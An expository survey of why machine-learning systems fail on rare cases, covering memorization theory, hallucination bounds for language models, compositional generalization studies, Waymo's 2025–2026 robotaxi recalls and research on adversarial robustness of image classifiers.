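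These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. If engineers change the software, or if the cars move from dry cities to snowy ones, the old miles no longer measure the current failure rate. The rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure for the strictest aviation standard mentioned earlier, one failure per billion hours. A brittle system could therefore pass any feasible test without encountering the situations in which it fails.

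### Why learners memorize single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows that when data has a long tail of rare cases, a learner does best by memorizing odd-looking examples. He counts an example's label as memorized if the learner gives that label when trained on the example but would be unlikely to give it otherwise.

His model divides each class into subpopulations, such as different species of birds photographed from different angles. Suppose that the learner cannot label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen a member, and that only one of the n photos in the training set comes from a particular subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all photos, memorizing the label improves accuracy on roughly 1/n of future cases. If it is a hundred times rarer, memorizing the label has almost no benefit. The learner cannot tell from a single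 photo which case applies, so if it ignores apparent outliers, it also loses the useful examples. For the same reason, memorizing a label can be the best choice even when the label is wrong, as long as it was more likely to be right than any other.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and frequencies proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and by Good–Turing the missing mass is also about 17%. With ten equally common classes, a guess about an unseen subpopulation is wrong nine times out of ten, so even the best learner has an error rate of about 15%. Failing to fit the singletons adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate.

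Experiments with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training example on a model, are consistent with the theory. In results that Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers. The comparison doesn't isolate memorization, because private training also adds noise. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far the theory's settings carry over to more typical datasets.

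If the theory does apply, a network's accuracy on many subpopulations depends on a single training example from each. One example is not enough to determine which features matter. If the only photo of an owl was taken at dusk, the network may learn to recognize either owls or dusk.

### Facts that occur once

Language models face the same problem with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, relate the rate of false statements to the missing mass. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model whose output matches the statistics of its source must therefore produce new birthday statements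 about as often. It cannot learn the right dates from that text, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

This bound requires many plausible but false statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic version of the bound guarantees nothing when the training text is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, though an additional assumption about probabilities removes the dependence on the text's size.

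Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They assume that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is then at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration by comparing how often the model assigns more than a set probability to training answers and to its own answers. If s is 20%, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 19%.

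The result concerns base models, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training. Standard pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues stress that a system can avoid these errors by abstaining. A system that answers from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is miscalibrated in the sense of the theorem, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

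Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach models to abstain because developers optimize for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Unlike the diagonal arguments for inevitable hallucination, this one predicts how often a model will err on questions people might actually ask. It also describes something close to brittleness, because a model that seldom gets Einstein's birthday wrong may get a lesser-known scientist's wrong, and a user may see no difference between the two questions. But the theorem applies only to facts that cannot be worked out from other facts, and many rare situations don't depend on such facts.

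### The argument from unbounded variety

Many rare situations are new combinations of familiar conditions. Suppose a driving situation has 50 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether a lane is closed and whether a cyclist is ahead. There are 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. At one new combination per second, seeing them all would take 36 million years. According to the argument from unbounded variety, a learner will therefore always meet situations for which its experience has not prepared it.

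The count alone exaggerates the difficulty, because some combinations are much more common than others. Suppose each condition holds independently 1% of the time. In 98.6% of situations, at most two conditions hold, and there are only 1,276 such combinations. But there are 19,600 combinations of exactly three, and more than half of them would still be missing from the data after a million examples.

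The best reply to the argument is that a learner doesn't need to see every combination if it grasps the parts and how they combine. Suppose a car should brake exactly when certain conditions hold and certain others do not. The rule can require each of the 50 conditions, exclude it or ignore it, so there are 3^50 possible rules. By the finite-class formula, about 6,000 examples are enough to learn, with 99% confidence, a rule with an error rate of at most 1%. A learner that finds the exact rule will brake correctly even in combinations it has never seen.

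This reply holds only if conditions combine in a regular way and the learner finds that regularity. If each combination could have any answer, the no-free-lunch counting argument would apply again. Even if the regularity exists, a rule that ignores a rare interaction may fit the training data as well as the correct rule does.

Even then, many of the parts may themselves be rare. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial sequences produced by a layered grammar, in which each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols by one of m rules. With v symbols per layer, L layers and equally common rules, a deep network learns to classify the sequences from roughly v × m^L examples. If there are 25 symbols per layer, 25 rules per symbol and three layers, and each symbol expands into two,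 the network needs about 390,000 examples, out of the roughly 150 billion sequences the grammar can produce.

Cagnetta and colleagues then made the frequencies of the rules in one layer follow a power law. Once the training set was large enough, the classification error shrank with the same exponent as for Hutter's memorizing learner, 1 − 1/a. The network no longer had to be trained on every sequence, but it still needed examples of the rare rules. For next-symbol prediction, however, the power law changed only the details of the learning curve, not its overall exponent.

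*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that a model can combine rare examples it has memorized to handle cases it has not seen.

### Tests of composition

Most recent tests find that language models do not reliably combine skills they learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both.

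*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model with 4 billion parameters. One version was trained on single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences of operations, where each step uses the result of the previous one. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on both single operations and sequences. The gap was widest on tasks where the model had to split a calculation into branches and merge the results. As these problems grew, the version trained on single operations soon fell to near-zero accuracy, although its accuracy on the individual steps was nearly perfect.

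One reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 30 independent steps without an error only 55% of the time. He and colleagues also point out that long sequences produce intermediate results unlike those in single-step training, so the model's own outputs create a distribution shift even though it was trained on each operation.

A few composed examples can make a large difference. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of problems so that the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

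*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that such examples may be essential. In its experiments on chained algebra problems, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the model had seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, performance did not improve, even though the model already had the individual skills. The paper notes a tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

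Models that learn to combine parts may still have trouble with some structures. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and produced solutions with structures absent from training. They remained unreliable on solutions with the nesting on the right, such as 20 − (3 × (7 − 2)). They did worse on these than on other solutions of the same depth, though the difference would hardly matter to a person who knows arithmetic.

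Robots and image models show similar limits. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent evidence that models which control robots from camera images and written instructions can struggle with new combinations of skills they have learned. In controlled experiments for *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that the variety of combinations in the training images mattered more than the number of images. They also proved that a few combinations are enough for perfect generalization if a model represents an image as a sum of separate contributions, such as one for shape and one for color. The widely used image models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations, but their representations were far from fully having this structure.

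If models need to learn from varied combinations, the long tail becomes an obstacle again. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that complex combinations of skills themselves follow a power law, so ordinary data contain few examples of most of them. Training on examples generated for selected combinations improved results on tests of instruction-following and on tasks for AI agents.

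The most favorable results come from changing the system around the model. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested harnesses, the software that controls what a language model reads and does at each step. The most successful one stores a long document outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the document into short pieces and sends each piece to a separate copy of the model. Each copy therefore gets an input of a familiar size, even if the whole task is much longer than any in training.

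Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, performance on the long tasks rose along with performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks, but much less of the improvement carried over to the long ones. The harness also helped the model transfer a strategy between subjects, such as from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar math problems.

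The method works only if the task divides into pieces the model can already handle reliably, and if training produces a way of dividing the task that still works at the new length. With another harness, the model learned habits such as having its copies read a fixed part of the data, which was enough for short documents but missed much of the material in long ones.

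## Rare situations on the road: driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Its record is the best-documented test of whether rare failures disappear with experience, because American companies must report crashes and safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo's cars had driven 22 million miles without a human driver by June 2024, according to Waymo (2024). By September 2025 they had driven 127 million, which the company equates with more than 150 human driving lifetimes (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025). Quartz (2026) puts the total at over 220 million by March 2026. The fleet grew from 3,067 cars in November 2025 to 4,488 a year later.

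### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest detailed comparison with human drivers covers five areas and runs to March 2026. Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These figures count all crashes, regardless of fault. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), which quotes them, adds that the gap might narrow if Waymo compared itself only with new cars that have modern driver-assistance features.

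*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, using data from an earlier 56.7 million miles. The human crash rates come from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven, matched to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's service. Waymo's crashes come from the reports companies must send to NHTSA.

Waymo produced this research itself, though it has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). This outside analysis supports the trend but not the size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

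The evidence on deaths is weaker. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Even 220 million miles is less than that.

In the 2024 comparison, Waymo's cars had 84% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers and 73% fewer crashes that caused an injury. After ten times as many miles, the reduction in injury crashes had grown to 82%, but the reduction in airbag crashes had hardly changed. The mix of cities also changed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the software gained from experience.

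The comparison also leaves out most of the failures that led to recalls in 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, but many of the failures happened on freeways. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything does not add to the crash rate either.

### Falling rates and rising counts

According to the same *Los Angeles Times* report, accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. The accident rate could still have fallen, because the number of accidents is the rate multiplied by the miles driven. If a fleet drives 50 million miles in one year with two accidents per million miles, and 200 million miles the next year with one per million, the rate halves but the number of accidents doubles from 100 to 200.

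A passenger deciding whether to take a ride should care about the rate of incidents. A fire department has to deal with the total number, so it would notice more trouble if the fleet grew faster than the rate fell, even as each car became safer.

Neither number directly measures brittleness. A direct measure would be how often the cars fail when they meet a particular situation. Suppose a car meets a lane closure once every 10,000 miles and wrongly drives into one closure in a hundred. It would make one incursion per million miles. Even if it drove into every closure, it would make only 100 incursions per million miles, and a crash rate would count only those that ended in a collision.

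### Closed freeway lanes

When Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in 2025, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Closed lanes had already caused trouble near a freeway in April 2024, when one Waymo pulled over in a coned-off area on a San Francisco on-ramp, and five others and several human drivers followed it into the closure. *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (San Francisco Standard, 2024) reports that the first car could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway, which Waymo's cars at the time used only with a human driver.

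On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

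NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both. An update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. All the cars had the update by June 29.

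The third cluster came after this update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

On November 6, a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In this maneuver, called a traffic break, police weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A competent driver can therefore handle a traffic break without having seen one before.

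California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard". The department said the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions taken after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. On November 19 it filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars over their handling of closed lanes. It was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

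There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The June update therefore did not eliminate the failure, but determining whether it lowered the failure rate would require the number of freeway miles or closures in each period. Waymo says none of the autumn closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

### Floods, school buses and hand signals

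On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and drove on. The error was in how the car responded to the water, so better flood detection alone would not have prevented it.

The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets. The restrictions seem to have missed some floods, which is a risk with any rule that relies on forecasts and maps to keep cars away from water.

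Waymo's school-bus failures began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterward, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing lights, but the software then classified them as blocking the bus, so they drove on while its stop arm was still out. The cars already had features to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the behavior before the release.

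Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17, 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least five more violations after the company had reported a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later NHTSA opened a query into whether the correction had failed, and *The Straits Times* reports that most of the violations happened after the correction. The failure did return, but the correction may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the later violations accumulated over a year in a growing fleet.

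The hand-signal recall followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signaled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally assume that the order to stop still held. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, so it is too early to tell whether the failure will return. Like the recall over closed lanes, which Waymo filed the same day, this one covers all 4,488 cars.

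### When many cars need help at once

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for guidance when they are unsure what to do. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Edward Markey says that the industry's standards and qualifications for these staff vary widely (Markey, 2026). Remote staff can prevent a difficult situation from becoming an accident, but only if the car detects that it needs help and someone is free to give it.

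In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to stop and take turns with other traffic at intersections where the lights are out. Many cars instead stopped and waited for help, and their requests overwhelmed the remote staff. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarizing a *Fast Company* investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

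This can happen even to a service that normally has plenty of staff. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help once every ten hours. If the requests are spread out, they create 200 minutes of work an hour, which keeps between three and four people busy. If all 1,000 cars ask at once, they create 2,000 minutes of work, and even ten people would need more than three hours to clear the queue. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to staffing when one event affects every car.

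Something similar happened seven months later, after the Fourth of July fireworks. Heavy traffic and unplanned road closures trapped Waymo cars in and around the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery power, and tow trucks had to remove them. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports around a dozen.

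Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, so the congestion alone is not evidence of brittleness, but it explains less well how some of the cars behaved. At one intersection, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one without driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Elsewhere that night, two cars drove into lit fireworks, and one, which was empty, caught fire.

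Waymo said it was always looking for ways to handle major traffic disruptions better. The city now uses geofences, virtual boundaries on a map, to keep the cars away from large events. This can prevent another jam after a fireworks display, but power cuts happen without warning.

The construction-zone failures show a different limit of remote help. If the software does not recognize a closure, nothing prompts the car to request guidance before entering it. Waymo's June changes included more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a freeway construction zone.

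### "Edge cases" and fleet-wide fixes

Engineers use the term "edge case" for an unusual situation at the limits of what a system can handle. Mawakana used it to describe a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the term for emergency scenes in a letter to the industry. CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* reports his complaint that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In the letter, published by NHTSA, he calls such scenes "not rare or extreme" and the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

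Morrison is right about the fleet as a whole, even if each car rarely encounters an emergency. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, the fleet encounters at least 50 such scenes every week. School buses and roadworks are even more common.

This also makes missing mass a poor explanation for most of the recalls. Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, cones and floods, and had written software to handle them. The failures often came from an unusual combination of familiar things, such as an officer's signal followed by a truck that hid the officer, so they fit the argument from unbounded variety better. Expansion adds to that variety. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) says that as Waymo spreads to 15 cities, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

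The best argument for optimism is that a single correction reaches every car. Waymo updated its entire fleet in 12 days, whereas a person who learns a lesson about school buses improves only their own driving. But a fleet-wide update had also spread the school-bus fault. Because the cars share software, they also tend to fail together, as when seven entered closed lanes on one day.

A correction also helps only with the situations it covers. The June update targeted construction zones in general, but the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Each correction may remove part of the problem and move the failure rate toward zero. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the public record doesn't include the number of closures, buses and floods that the cars handled correctly.

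### Simulation and deliberate oversampling

Engineers can create rare events in simulation or on a test track instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo (2023) cites collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes as evidence of safety, alongside its data from public roads.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that ordinary driving data are not enough because safety-critical events are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them. A learner can easily miss that little information among the ordinary cases. Suppose one training example in a million shows how to handle a dangerous scene, and the learner adjusts its weights after every batch of 1,000 examples. About 999 of every 1,000 batches will contain no such scene.

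The usual remedy is to oversample, which means including rare events in simulation much more often than they occur in reality. To estimate the real failure rate, engineers then have to correct for the change. If a situation has probability p on the road and q in the simulator, each simulated failure in that situation counts as

p/q

of a failure. This method is called importance sampling.

Suppose a lane closure occurs on one trip in 10,000 and the software mishandles 2% of closures. The true failure rate is two per million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 100 failures. If the simulator includes a closure in half of all trips, 10,000 trips are enough, since they contain 5,000 closures and about 100 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000 because closures are 5,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road. The weighted total is 0.02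 failures in 10,000 trips, or two per million.

This 5,000-fold saving depends on knowing p and on simulating closures realistically. If the simulated cones always stand in neat rows, the estimate will be wrong for closures where they don't. If nobody thought of a situation, its q is zero and it adds nothing to the estimate, however often the car would fail in it. An engineer might well simulate an officer's hand signals but not a truck that hides the officer after the car has stopped.

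Oversampling can also cause false alarms, because it makes rare events look more common than they are. If half the trips in a car's training data include a closure, the car may brake for stray cones. Engineers can correct this by applying the same weights in training, but each rare example then has less influence, so they have to balance missed closures against needless stops.

Waymo validated its correction before sending it to the fleet in November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

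## Failures under small, deliberately chosen changes

A driverless taxi encounters difficult situations by chance, but people can also search for a system's failures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a system give a wrong answer. In photos, the change is often too faint for people to notice.

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Each photo consists of 3,072 color values between 0 and 1, and the test allows each value to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test photos that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Researchers can't try every change, so they run strong automated searches for changes that cause errors, and a better search might lower the score. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and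 Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

### How a small error region comes close to everything

One explanation applies to any classifier. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point was on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3.

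Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose a classifier errs only on a cap around the north pole that contains 1% of the sphere. The cap begins at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.1 away from an error, compared with about 1.41 between two random points on the sphere.

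A cap is the shape that keeps errors farthest from other points on average. For any classifier with accuracy p on a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. To double the distance in the example, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to less than two in a million. One of the networks made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

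The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers can be learned for this problem. Gilmer and colleagues used unlimited data to train a network whose structure suited spheres, and it learned a perfect rule. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest sample. Two random points on the same sphere are almost always nearly the same distance apart, so the method uses a point's distances to the training points to identify its sphere.

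Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U compares the class's highest probability density with that of a class spread evenly over all possible images. If U is 1, the probability at a distance of 1 is 99.97%. Two random images of CIFAR-10's size are about 23 apart.

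Photos do not cover the possible images evenly, because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. If each of the 3,072 values in a class were uniform over half its range, U would be 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 18. That is most of the distance between two random images. The theorem therefore guarantees little about real photos unless their classes are far more spread out than this.

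The theorem also counts changes that actually turn one kind of object into another. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates arguments like this from those that require the classifier to be wrong about the changed image. If classes filled the whole space of images, every image would be near a true border between classes, so even a perfect labeling would have adversarial examples of the kind the theorem counts.

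High dimension is not enough to cause the problem either. Replacing each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels raises the number of dimensions, but Shafahi and colleagues prove that the best possible robustness, relative to the size of the image, stays the same. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the distance measure. Zhao likewise doubts that geometry alone explains practical adversarial examples.

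Gilmer and colleagues also compared a real network with a geometric limit. For handwritten digits, they constructed an imaginary error region that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A trained network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Its error rate therefore did not make its low robustness unavoidable.

### A rule that is both accurate and robust

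The most direct reply to the inevitability arguments is a measurement of how far apart real image classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports this distance for four image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training photos from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some color value, about seven times the permitted change of 0.03. The classes in the other three collections were also more than twice the permitted change apart, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images.

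If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class is always right, even after any change smaller than r. The changed image is less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class. An accurate and robust rule therefore exists for these collections when changes are of the usual size.

The measurements cover a finite number of photos, and some unseen cat might look more like a dog. Yang and colleagues reply that such pairs must be rare, since they hardly ever occur in the test sets. A larger difficulty is that their rule requires knowing every image in each class, which a learner does not. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a learner may be unable to find a robust rule from its data even if one exists and an accurate rule is easy to learn. For example,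 if one faint pixel always reveals the label, a learner can be perfectly accurate using that pixel alone, but a tiny change to it will flip the answer.

### Data, accuracy and size

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a simple classification problem, learning a robust rule can take more examples than learning an accurate one. In one version of the problem, each input has 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 or −1 in one class, and all the signs are reversed in the other. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides these averages in any single input.

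A learner that has seen one labeled example can classify a new input by checking whether it points in broadly the same direction. With 10,000 features, this works 99.99% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out. But an attacker can shift every feature by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, in whichever direction favors the wrong label. These shifts add up, and robust accuracy (accuracy under this attack) falls almost to zero. If the learner instead uses the average of ten examples, its weights contain much less noise and its robust accuracy is about 99.5%.

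Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that in some problems accuracy and robustness conflict however much data the learner has. Suppose one strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features are each only slightly correlated with it. A classifier that adds up the weak features can be almost perfect. But an attacker can reverse those correlations by shifting each weak feature slightly, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature and be wrong 5% of the time.

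Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker in this example must be able to move the weak features from one class's average to the other's. In the image datasets they measured, the permitted changes are much smaller than the distance between classes. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

Their experiments support this but do not settle it. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the learner trains on images that an automated search has altered to fool it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy on ordinary test photos from 93.8% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on photos altered to fool the network, was about 93% for training photos but only 44% for new ones, so the network was robust mainly on photos it had already seen. With a related method, randomly switching off parts of the network during training raised robust accuracy from 48.6%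 to 52.3% and slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

Robustness can also depend on the size of the network. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that, for a broad class of problems with noisy labels, a smooth fit to n examples needs about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. A fit is smooth if small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Without this requirement, about n parameters can be enough. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photos with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would need roughly 150 million parameters, or fewer if the photos vary in fewer than 3,072 dimensions. Networks of that size already exist, so the theorem does not rule out robustness.

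### How robust image classifiers have become

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that year's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with small changes chosen to fool the network, 73.71%. The same network scored 93.68% on unaltered images. It was trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Network size was not the main obstacle, since a network with 79 million parameters beat an earlier one with 267 million using the same amount of computation for training.

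Researchers trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results. The results suggest that accuracy on deliberately altered inputs would level off near 90%, and that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

To see whether the remaining 10% reflected a weakness of machines, three people looked at the 2,629 altered photos that had fooled the best network and identified about 64% correctly. Assuming they would have recognized all the other altered photos, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, the same as the predicted limit for machines. In 727 of the photos, the changes had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like something else. With those photos excluded, the network scored 79% and people about 96%. The three people all belonged to the research team,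 and the search had targeted the network's weaknesses, so their scores are only a rough estimate of human robustness.

The amount of data needed may be falling. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 61.3% robust accuracy for a mid-sized network trained with 200,000 generated images, about the same as an earlier method achieved with 100 million. But networks usually become much less reliable as the permitted change grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network's robust accuracy falls from 47% at the usual limit to 22% at twice that limit and 11% at four times. Robust accuracy is also lower on harder tasks. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), one established method gives a small network 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 25% on a similar collection with 100 classes.

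Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that neural networks were still far less robust than human vision. They attributed this to the enormous variety of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. CIFAR-10 photos of one class vary substantially in only about 10 of the 3,072 possible directions, but the images that a standard network confidently calls cats vary in about 3,060. Most of these images look like random noise to people. If they fill nearly the whole space, every photo of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently calls a cat.

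Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had about 250. This is a correlation, and the comparison with people is indirect because the human figure describes a set of photographs. People would also accept as cats many images that no camera has taken, such as a cat photo with faint noise in every pixel.

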